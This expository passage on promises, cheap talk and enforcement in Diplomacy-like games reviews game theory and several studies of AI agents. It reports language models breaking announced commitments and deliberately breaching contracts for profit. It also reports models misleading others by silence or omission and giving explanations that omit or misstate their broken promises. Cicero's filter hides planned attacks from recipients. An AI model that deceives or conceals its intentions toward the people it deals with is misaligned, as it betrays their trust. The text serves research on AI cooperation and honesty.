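If both hunt stag, neither gains by switching, since a hunter who leaves for rabbits drops from 9 to 8. So if Artemis says she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she has a reason to do it, which makes the statement self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because she would say the same thing if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits. She would still want Calliope to hunt stag, since she would get 8 if Calliope did and only 7 if Calliope competed for the rabbits. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns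 nothing from the promise.

Calliope also needs a lot of reassurance before hunting stag. If Artemis hunts stag with probability *p*, Calliope expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from hunting rabbits. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above seven eighths.

Neighbours in Diplomacy face a similar choice when they agree to leave a border province empty. Both can then send their armies elsewhere, but a player who keeps the agreement while the other breaks it may lose a home centre. They are playing Aumann's game if a surprise attack gains less than lasting peace would. If it gains more, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the promise fails both tests.

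Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong, but suspect that talking would still help the hunters cooperate considerably. People seem to lie less and doubt each other less than game theory predicts. In one experiment they cite, by Valley and colleagues, bargainers who could talk gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum for people with private information. In others, by Cooper and colleagues, talking helped players coordinate even though they preferred different outcomes. Many people also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when the stakes are moderate, as if they wanted to cooperate as long as the other player did.

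This evidence suggests that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, which gives others some reason to believe their promises. It does not directly test Aumann's argument, and programs will not necessarily be truthful in the same way.

### Agreeing on who gets what

Talk can fail even when both players are sincere. Suppose the Austrian and Russian armies can capture a Turkish province if one moves in and the other supports it. The one that moves in gains 2 and the supporter gains 1, but both get nothing if they choose the same role. If they cannot talk and neither has a better claim, the equilibrium is for each to move in with probability two thirds. The attack then succeeds 44% of the time.

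Now suppose each player announces a plan once, at the same moment. Both have a reason to follow the plans if they fit together, but if the plans clash, the players are in the same position as before they made the announcements. In equilibrium, each claims the better role 80% of the time, and the attack succeeds 62% of the time. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that cheap talk helps in games of this kind but cannot fully coordinate the players if their interests conflict even slightly.

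Whether a promise is worth believing also depends on who else hears it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can either discipline a speaker or spoil the speaker's relationship with the first. England can promise the support of its army in Belgium to both France and Germany if it talks to them separately, but not if they are both listening. However, England might also hesitate to make France an honest offer in public, because Germany would hear it and prepare.

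### When next year matters enough

A player who will need the same ally next year has another reason to keep faith. Suppose an alliance brings a player one centre a year, while betrayal brings three at once and ends the alliance for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight the player gives next year compared with this one. The year after that has a weight of δ², and so on, so keeping faith is worth

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

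Betrayal is worth 3 and keeping faith is worth 1/(1 − δ), so keeping faith is at least as good when δ is at least two thirds.

This weight depends on trust as well as patience. A player may care about every year equally but see a 40% chance each year that the alliance will collapse anyway, perhaps because the ally will strike first. Then δ is 0.6 and the alliance is worth only 2.5 centres, so betrayal is the better choice. Two allies who suspect each other can therefore both have good reason to attack, even if neither wanted to at the start. The prospect of retaliation makes betrayal less attractive. If the former ally would take back a centre every year, keeping the promise is worthwhile as long as δ is at least one half.

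When δ is high enough, a promise to cooperate for as long as the other player does is self-committing. Farrell and Rabin point out that it is still not self-signalling, because a player who plans to attack next turn also wants the ally to believe it. It becomes self-signalling only if retaliation would leave the traitor sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

A known end date undermines the alliance. In the final year, a player gains three centres by betraying and only one by staying loyal, and there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players know this, they expect the alliance to collapse that year whatever they do, so they have no reason to stay loyal in the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

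Allies in Diplomacy know that their partnership must end if either is to win, and they can see the end approaching as they gain supply centres. But they do not know exactly when it will come, which gives them some reason to stay loyal. If one ally attacks the other, the remaining players see it on the board and may be slower to trust the attacker, although they have only the victim's word that a private promise was broken. The attacker may also need the victim's help later to stop someone else from winning.

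The prospect of a shared draw can also discourage betrayal, but how much depends on the scoring. Suppose three players have 12, 12 and 10 centres, and one of the leaders takes three centres from the other just before they agree to a draw. If survivors share equally, the attacker gets a third either way. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the attacker's score rises from 37% to 55%.

### What language models do with an announcement

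*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would stick to a public announcement when they could privately do something else. It used six games for groups of three to five players. In three of them, each player has two options: to volunteer for a burdensome task or not, to order a cheap or an expensive dish when splitting the bill, or to go or not go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half the group go. In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5, which is how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common fund, or how much effort to put into a project whose quality is set by the member who makes the least effort.

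Each game lasted one round. The prompt described the payoffs and listed what the model and the others had announced, and the model then chose its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

Shi and colleagues call every departure from an announced action a lie, though "broken commitment" is more accurate. They sort these departures into four classes by their effect if everyone else did as they had announced. A win-win departure benefits the model without harming the group, and a selfish one benefits the model at the group's expense. An altruistic departure helps the group but not the model, and a sabotaging one helps neither.

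For example, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will take two, and the others have announced four each, which makes ten. Taking one instead counts as a win-win lie, because the model gets one fish rather than none and saves the lake for everyone.

The table gives the results as percentages. The four class columns, from the master's thesis *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), show how often a model made a departure of that class when one was possible. The last column shows the share of broken announcements that the model's explanation did not mention.

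| Model | All departures | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2 | 95 | 54 | 22 | 12 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7 | 96 | 54 | 21 | 7 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 91 | 54 | 21 | 4 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9 | 67 | 22 | 49 | 34 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6 | 68 | 34 | 21 | 38 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 53 | 52 | 25 | 26 | 19 |
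| GPT-5-nano | 55.5 | 82 | 44 | 21 | 5 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0 | 68 | 20 | 42 | 22 | 47 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4 | 36 | 10 | 28 | 25 | 59 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B had the same overall rate, but Qwen3-235B was much more likely to profit at the group's expense. Some of the sabotage was probably a failed gamble, since a player who backs out of volunteering gains if someone else steps in but loses heavily if nobody does.

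The overall rates of broken promises are less alarming than they look, because a player that ignored its announcements would break them in 66.7% of scenarios on average. The researchers assigned the announcements and tried every possible one, so such a player would match its announcement by chance half the time in the two-option games and one time in six in the others. GPT-5-mini's results fit these chance rates in every game, and seven of the other eight models had lower rates of broken promises. The models evidently gave the announcements little weight, but they had not chosen to make these promises, and the prompt told them to maximise their own payout.

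The researchers also had GPT-5.1 classify the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. About half did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering", while 5% used words like "lie" or "break promise". The remaining 12% included strategic reasoning, for instance that nobody could see the agent's choice.

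Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without showing awareness of it. By their own counts, this describes only four of the nine: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-v3.2. The other five acknowledged the broken promise more often than not. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model may have been aware of its announcement without mentioning it. The explanations can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once wrote that it had announced zero fish "to encourage others to catch more", when the researchers had picked the number.

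A one-round game can test whether a model gives any weight to an announcement for its own sake, but not whether the model would keep a promise to preserve an alliance, because there is no later round in which it could lose that alliance.

### Promises that models choose for themselves

Shi's thesis also covers repeated games, in which five copies of a model played ten rounds together. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made an announcement of its own choosing and then acted in secret. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of announcements that each model broke.

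| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the bill | 96.7 | 98.4 | 26.7 |
| Crowded bar | 49.3 | 98.6 | 36.6 |
| Volunteering | 29.2 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Shared lake | 74.2 | 10.2 | 53.8 |
| Common fund | 25.5 | 87.6 | 19.8 |
| Group project | 15.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

The group project fits Farrell and Rabin's theory well. The lowest effort sets everyone's reward, so if the others believe a player's promise of full effort and work hard, that player does best by working hard too. A player who plans to do little gains nothing by misleading the others. GPT-5.2 and Claude kept their word more often in this game than in any other, and the copies of Claude always put in full effort.

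Splitting the bill is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the five diners gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who orders the expensive dish alone gets 6.8. If one such order would make everyone choose the expensive dish from then on, ordering the cheap dish is worthwhile only if a diner values the next round at least 79% as much as the current one.

The copies of GPT-5.2 nearly always announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got a payoff of 2 each. The copies of Claude did the same in the first round, then mostly kept their word. They did this by announcing the expensive dish truthfully, not by cooperating, since their payoffs stayed at 2.

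Llama's copies broke 98.4% of their announcements but earned an average payoff of 2.99 each, almost as much as full cooperation would give them. They must have announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, because an average of 2.99 is possible only if about 99% of the orders were for the cheap dish. This contradicts Shi's explanation that they announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and occasionally cooperated. Although the broken promises hurt nobody, the copies rated their trust in one another at only 1.07 out of 5.

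Repetition produced some cooperation in the common fund game. Claude's copies contributed nothing in the first round and about two of their five tokens each by the last round, whereas GPT-5.2's copies ended up contributing almost nothing. The prompts did not say how many rounds there would be, so these games do not test how agents behave when they know which round is the last.

The private plans show whether a model already meant to break its word before it spoke. When splitting the bill, all three models had planned to break at least 98% of the announcements they broke. The prompt asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. But when GPT-5.2 broke a promise to volunteer, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time. It usually backed out after others had offered.

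Shi also mixed the models. A single Llama that announced first among four copies of Claude got 0.02 a round when splitting the bill, while the Claudes averaged 2.62. Yet Llama's trust in the Claudes rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five. Shi suggests that Llama treats announcements as commitments and Claude treats them as cheap talk. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the all-Llama groups, where Llama ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one.

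In Diplomacy, players can also decline to make a promise. Shi's last experiment allowed this by making messages optional. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered supplies for a shared settlement and could report what they found. When each copy aimed to finish with the most resources, they sent about half as many messages as when they all aimed to keep the settlement alive. In 93% of the rounds in which the competitive copies planned to mislead the others, they sent no deceptive message. They kept quiet or left out part of what they knew, so a count of false statements or broken promises would have missed nearly all of these attempts to mislead.

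## Agreements that bind and penalties for breaking promises

The rules of Diplomacy do not enforce promises, but some researchers have built versions of the game in which the software carries out every deal. Others have let agents break their deals and given the victims a way to retaliate. These experiments help separate the problem of getting a partner to keep a deal from the problem of finding a deal worth making.

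### Deals that nobody could break

In 2017 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between negotiating programs, added a Diplomacy league. The league ran on BANDANA, a platform where agents negotiate through formal proposals instead of conversation. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of an agent. A ready-made program called D-Brane chose the orders and always obeyed the negotiator's deals.

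According to *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019), a deal can include several order commitments and several demilitarised zones. An order commitment binds a power to give a particular order in a particular season. A demilitarised zone binds several powers to stay out of certain provinces for a season. For instance, France, Germany and Italy might agree not to enter Belgium in spring 1903.

Since nobody could cheat, an agent only had to judge whether a deal was good. Madoff, Tan's agent for the 2017 contest, did this with a fixed formula. When another power asked Madoff to support an attack, half of the request's score depended on how much Madoff needed the unit for something else. The other half depended on how strong and how friendly the other powers were. Madoff added 5 points to a power's record when that power supported it and subtracted 10 when that power attacked it. The published formula seems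 to contain a mistake, because it makes Madoff more willing to help attack a power that has been friendly.

Removing the risk of betrayal did not make these agents successful. In 2017 and 2018, no entry did better than a D-Brane that never negotiated. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers made the 2019 contest easier by giving the negotiators powers that work well together. In the first round, four copies of an entry played against three D-Branes that did not negotiate. All five entries again failed to outperform D-Brane, scoring between 14.47 and 14.75 against its 15.15.

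In the second round, the entries played one another. An agent called Oslo A scored 6.68, while D-Brane playing without negotiating scored 5.56 and the next-best entry scored 5.06. Oslo A used D-Brane to choose its moves, then asked the other players to support them. Its designers had also meant it to answer proposals, but bugs prevented this, so it received support without committing its own units to anything.

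Because of the same bugs, four copies of Oslo A never made a deal with one another in the first round, so they were in effect playing as D-Branes that made no deals. They still scored 14.62, about half a point below D-Brane, so a first-round gap of that size is not evidence that the other entries' deals did harm. The second round is better evidence, since three of the four entries scored less than the D-Brane that made no deals. One of them, Saitama, became the official winner under a fallback rule that counted accepted proposals.

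Aydoğan and colleagues noticed that most agents proposed deals only for the current turn. But two Diplomacy players can rarely both gain from helping each other in the same turn. More often, one has to help now and get help in return later.

### Working out what a deal is worth

Kramár and colleagues had much more success with deals that covered only the next turn, because their agents simulated each deal before agreeing to it. They added two ways of negotiating to agents trained with Anthony and colleagues' method for no-press Diplomacy, without changing the networks. In both, a deal is a contract between two players that limits which orders they may give.

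Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace between two players. Neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect only if both players propose it. To decide whether to propose peace, an agent samples likely orders for all players and averages its estimated chance of winning on the next turn. It then replaces any of the two players' orders that would violate the peace and recalculates the average. If the average is higher under peace, the agent proposes it. A player can be at peace with several others at once.

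The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more specific contracts, which fix every order both players will give. Each player sends one proposal to each of the others. It then chooses a single contract from those it has sent and received, and two players have a deal only if they both choose the same one. A greedy proposal is likely to fail because the other player probably has better offers.

An agent preparing a proposal samples many sets of orders for itself and for its partner. It keeps the most promising sets on each side, pairs each of its own with each of the partner's, and simulates the results. To pick one of these pairs, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that maximises the product of the two players' gains:

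$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the players' chances of winning with the deal, and *d*<sub>1</sub><sup>0</sup> and *d*<sub>2</sub><sup>0</sup> are their chances without it. A deal that leaves either player worse off does not count. Suppose each player has a 0.10 chance of winning without a deal, and they can choose among three deals:

| Chances with the deal | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Product |
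|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 and 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 0.20 and 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

The rule picks the equal deal, although the third deal produces the largest total gain. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both players, and it treats players in identical positions the same way. Its choice also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's gains, since doubling one player's scale doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

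However, the rule can also favour an unequal deal. Suppose the first player could make a deal with someone else that would raise its chance to 0.13. Its gains from the three deals fall to 0.03, 0.01 and 0.07, and the products become 0.0006, 0.0004 and 0.0007. The third deal now has the highest product, and the second player gets only 0.11. A good alternative therefore helps a player even if it never uses that alternative. Kramár and colleagues' agents allow for this by simulating the deals that every pair of players might make, updating each player's best alternative, and repeating the process.

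The researchers then mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that chose moves in the same way. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage was greatest when only one player was silent. If the seven players' win rates add up to one, a ratio of 2.49 means each of the six negotiators won about 15.6% of the time and the silent player about 6.3%. Most of that difference came from the silent player winning less than an equal share, which is 14.3%. The comparison does not show that Propose-Choose is the better protocol in general, because its contracts were also more detailed.

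### Agents that break their deals

Until then, the software had made every contract binding. Kramár and colleagues next let some agents break their contracts, while the original negotiators still kept theirs and trusted others to do the same.

The Simple Deviator makes deals like any other negotiator, then chooses its orders as if it had made none. The Conditional Deviator exploits the deal by assuming that its partner will keep it. It compares the best orders it can find with the best orders the contract allows, and breaks the contract if doing so looks even slightly better. Simple Deviators clearly beat the trusting negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the trusting negotiators did.

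Neither deviator plans to break a deal when it makes one. Both negotiate exactly as the faithful agents do and consider their orders only afterwards. Their promises are therefore not lies, even when they break them, although the victims lose just as much as if they had been.

The researchers built two kinds of defender. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents also try to make that player lose. For the rest of the game, they choose the orders that maximise

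$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where *V<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own chance of winning, *V<sub>j</sub>* is the offender's, and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. A Sanctioning Agent will therefore give up two percentage points of its own chance to take three from the offender.

Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, but they could still win more often than the Binary Negotiators when there were few Binary Negotiators to refuse them. Punishment worked better, and the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them.

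A Conditional Deviator is easy to punish because it breaks contracts for tiny gains, often early in the game. The researchers therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the players it has made deals with are too weak to punish it much. It then behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. To find the best thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations, each in more than 40,000 games with one deviator and six Sanctioning Agents.

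| Learned Deviator with the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games when each of the others wins about 14.2%. With about 40,000 games per setting, a difference this small is hard to distinguish from luck, especially since it comes from the best of many settings.

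### Whether punishment keeps agents honest

Bachrach and Kramár (2022) conclude in their summary of the work, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that punishing broken promises helps to keep agents honest. The Learned Deviator's results support this if honesty is measured by the number of broken contracts. But a player who made 100 deals and broke only the last would have kept 99% of them, and the broken one could have decided the game. The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it broke a contract. It would have won some of those games anyway, because it waited until it was strong before breaking a contract, but its few breaches came when they were likely to matter most.

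Human players also often keep their promises for most of the game and then make one crucial betrayal near the end. Kramár and colleagues suggest that both people and programs do this because the game rewards it.

Punishing an offender also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. Suppose a Sanctioning Agent gives up two percentage points of its chance to take three from the offender. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gain a total of five points without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that agents that keep learning might stop punishing or begin to break contracts themselves. They describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium.

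The threat works in these experiments because the agents cannot change their minds. A Sanctioning Agent keeps punishing until the game ends, even if peace would serve it better, whereas a human victim might accept an apology because a third player has become more dangerous. Late in the game, a victim with almost no chance of winning loses little by taking revenge, so the threat is easy to believe, but the victim has few units left to carry it out. The Learned Deviator's second threshold identifies such moments.

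To be deterred, a deviator must also know that punishment is coming. The Learned Deviator needed no warning because the researchers had tuned it over many thousands of games against opponents that always punished. A player facing six strangers has to guess how they will react to a broken agreement.

Breaches of formal contracts are easier to punish than broken promises made in conversation, because a program can compare the orders with the contract and detect every breach without error. In conversation, England might say that it will "probably" support France, promise help next year, or pass on a false story about Germany. It might also do exactly what it promised while helping France's enemies elsewhere. A Sanctioning Agent would have no clear rule for any of these cases. If it punished honest mistakes, it could lose a useful ally, and if it excused them, other players could disguise their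 betrayals as mistakes.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations for language models

Language models can read the terms of an agreement and propose their own, so researchers can test several remedies on the same agents. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models and four games in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the others, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

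When the models played once with no remedy, the newer ones almost always refused to cooperate. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then tried several changes to the rules:

- **Repetition:** The same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players changed partners every round but saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
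- **Mediation:** Players could let a mediator act for them. Its plan was public, and might be to cooperate if everyone used it and not otherwise.
- **Contracts:** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, and the software enforced these payments.

For mediation and contracts, every model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which to use. Players could still reject the winning contract or act without the mediator.

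A contract can remove the temptation to defect. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2, each gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

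The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero means they did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Remedy | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
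| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players, so the differences must come from how the models handled them. Choosing an action was easy with a contract in force, but to use a reputation, a model had to interpret a stranger's past and predict how others would later judge its own behaviour. The models did this badly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Against a partner who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time, without allowing for the possibility that the partner had been punishing someone else. The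 fuller record did not help, though the gap between the two forms of reputation is small compared with the variation in the results.

These results suggest that reputation is a weak substitute for enforcement, at least among these models. They also contrast with an earlier experiment that Tewolde and colleagues cite, in which people tended to give more when someone other than the person they had helped would return the favor.

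Some models gained more from contracts than others. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Bargaining may be harder when models have unequal roles. In the one *CoopEval* game with such roles, most models' contracts secured cooperation only 50% to 67% of the time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports poor results when models bargain in asymmetric settings.

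A contract protects the parties less if they can renegotiate it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied hold-up, a problem that arises when one party has to invest first. Once the money is spent, the other party can demand better terms, and an investor who expects this will invest too little. As the title indicates, an agreement that the two agents could renegotiate did not prevent hold-up.

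Language models also broke contracts in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), where they acted as customers and suppliers under contracts written in ordinary language. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit than a rule-following reference agent by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games. The models remained unreliable even when the chance of being able to fulfil a contract rose from 55% to 95%, so difficult terms were not the cause. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customer breaches and 55.6% of supplier breaches as deliberate.

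Although the models broke contracts themselves, they retaliated in at least 89.5% of the games in which a partner broke one. The reference agent also retaliates, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol still came out ahead by breaking contracts with it, so its retaliation evidently hurt them less than breaking the contracts helped them. Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviators did not come out ahead when most of their opponents were Sanctioning Agents, which spent the rest of the game trying to make them lose.

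## How Cicero tied its messages to its planned moves

Standard full-press Diplomacy has no enforceable contracts, so an agent has to persuade other players to help it. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, was the first agent to do this about as well as strong human players. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it to choose its orders first and then write messages that fitted them. When Cicero promised to support France, its plan was supposed to include the support order already.

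Cicero's two main parts are a planning program, which decides what to do, and a language model, which writes the messages. The planning program is based on piKL, the method that searches for good orders while staying close to human play. The planner controls the language model through an intent, which consists of the orders Cicero plans to give and those it is trying to get the message's recipient to give.

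### One turn

A turn goes through these steps:

1. Cicero takes in the board, the recent orders and all its conversations. A network trained on human games predicts every power's orders from them.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions to allow for what each player stands to gain, then chooses the orders that should score best against them.
3. Cicero forms an intent for the player it is about to write to.
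4. The language model writes several candidate messages to fit the intent.
5. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's position. Cicero sends one of the rest.
6. Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again. When time runs out, it plays the orders in its latest plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero's intent changes its messages in a game where it plays England. If England plans to take Belgium with French help, the language model generates a message asking France to support an army moving from Edinburgh to Belgium. If the plan is instead to help France take Belgium, the message offers England's support.

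Cicero chooses its own half of the intent by planning, but it can only request the recipient's half. It therefore considers only orders that the recipient is reasonably likely to give and that a person might plausibly bring up at that point in the conversation. It then asks for whichever would help Cicero most.

Cicero also had to decide when to write. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so an agent that copied the average would miss chances to cooperate. They therefore had Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game. After that, it tried to write to any player if its first plan of the turn relied on that player's help or involved attacking a common enemy together.

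### Predicting what the others will do

An agent that predicts orders by imitation alone is easy to fool. In one test position, Bakhtin and colleagues' imitation network gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave an 85% chance that England would convoy the army to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, players rarely send such thanks unless there has been an agreement, so the network had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one. If an agent playing England had simply followed this network, Russia could have used messages like this to choose England's orders.

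Cicero starts from the imitation network's prediction of players' orders, which takes the conversation into account. piKL then makes orders more likely if they would benefit the player giving them. Cicero therefore gives less weight to a proposal that would hurt the player who made it, without trying to label messages as true or false.

For example, suppose Italy promises Austria that it will not attack Trieste, and the imitation network puts the chance of an attack at 10%. With the range of λ values that Cicero uses, and leaving out some smaller adjustments, piKL would change that chance as follows:

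| Effect of attacking on Italy's expected score | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points higher | 60% |
| No difference | 10% |
| 5 percentage points lower | 3% |

The promise is the same in all three cases, but Cicero relies on it much less when Italy would gain by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin similarly ask whether a speaker would have a reason to do what they say.

The same calculation protects Cicero from bad requests. In another example, Cicero is playing France and has offered to end a war with England. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French fleet going back to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts a 90% chance of an attack, keeps its armies on the coast and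 attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees to leave on the condition that France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, which would leave both open to attack, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

The planner also has to account for what each player knows. If Cicero is playing Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France does not know this and cannot respond to it. Cicero therefore makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player.

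The other players may also have made secret deals with one another. Germany, for instance, may have agreed to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich. Cicero cannot tell which, but the German support and the French move will probably match. It therefore samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as coordinated human orders usually do. It then chooses its own orders in response to this weighted mixture.

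### Learning to write messages that fit a plan

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. It first learned from internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained it on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. For each message, the model received the earlier conversation, the board, the recent orders and the sender's rating from 1 to 5, and learned to predict what the sender wrote. When Cicero played, the researchers always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

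Training the model also required the intent behind each message, which the players had never recorded. The orders they went on to give were an unreliable substitute, because a player who promises support and then attacks may have been lying or may have changed their mind after a later conversation. Training on those orders would have paired many friendly messages with hostile orders, and the model could have learned to write friendly promises before an attack.

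Cicero's developers trained another network to work out which orders each message implied. To keep lies out of its training data, they used a language model to estimate how likely someone was to complain at the start of the next turn, with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates.

To exclude later changes of mind, the researchers showed the network the conversation only up to the message in question. They then added two invented messages in which both players said they had entered the orders. The network predicted what the players would do if the conversation had ended there in agreement, and the researchers used this prediction as the message's intent.

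The researchers tested the method on 194 messages that they had labelled by hand. A basic version of the network predicted the labelled orders for 77% of the messages, and the final version did so for 97%. Adding the invented agreements and removing the suspected lies both improved its accuracy.

The language model learned mainly from examples in which the message matched the planned orders. During a game, Cicero gives the model the orders it plans to play, and the model should write a message that agrees with them. The researchers therefore expected Cicero's messages to be truthful at the time it sent them.

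Two expert players compared this model with simpler versions in 126 situations. The table shows the percentage of messages they judged to fit the position, to fit the agent's plan, and to be notably better than an average person's.

| What the model saw | Fits position | Fits plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
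| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The experts were members of the research team and had picked situations they found interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message. Giving the model the intent made the biggest difference to whether its messages fitted the plan. About 7% of the full model's messages still did not fit, which is one reason Cicero also needed filters.

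### Filtering the messages

The first filter removes nonsense. To build it, the researchers damaged real messages, for example by replacing Paris with Picardy, and had weak language models write faulty ones. They trained 16 classifiers to tell messages like these from real ones. Cicero drops a candidate message if any of the 16 gives it a high enough probability of being nonsense. The filter caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages that experts had labelled. It rejected 53% of the messages it checked in Cicero's games against people.

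The second filter compares the message with Cicero's plan. A network estimates how likely Cicero's planned orders are given the conversation, first without the new message and then with it. If the message makes those orders noticeably less likely, Cicero drops it. The researchers calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 65% of the contradictions and also rejected 24% of the other messages.

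A third filter removes messages that would harm Cicero's position. In a talk at Stanford, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, explained that the language model receives the whole plan as input, including any attack on the player it is writing to, and does not account for the need to keep the attack secret. In early testing, Cicero told France of its hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board."

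To prevent this, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and estimates how well its planned orders would then do. For example, if a message reveals an attack to France, France will defend itself and the attack will probably fail. When the estimates differ enough, Cicero drops the three worst candidates and picks one of the other five at random. The researchers set the threshold so that Cicero would drop candidates about 15% of the time. When experts compared a message Cicero had kept with one it had dropped and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

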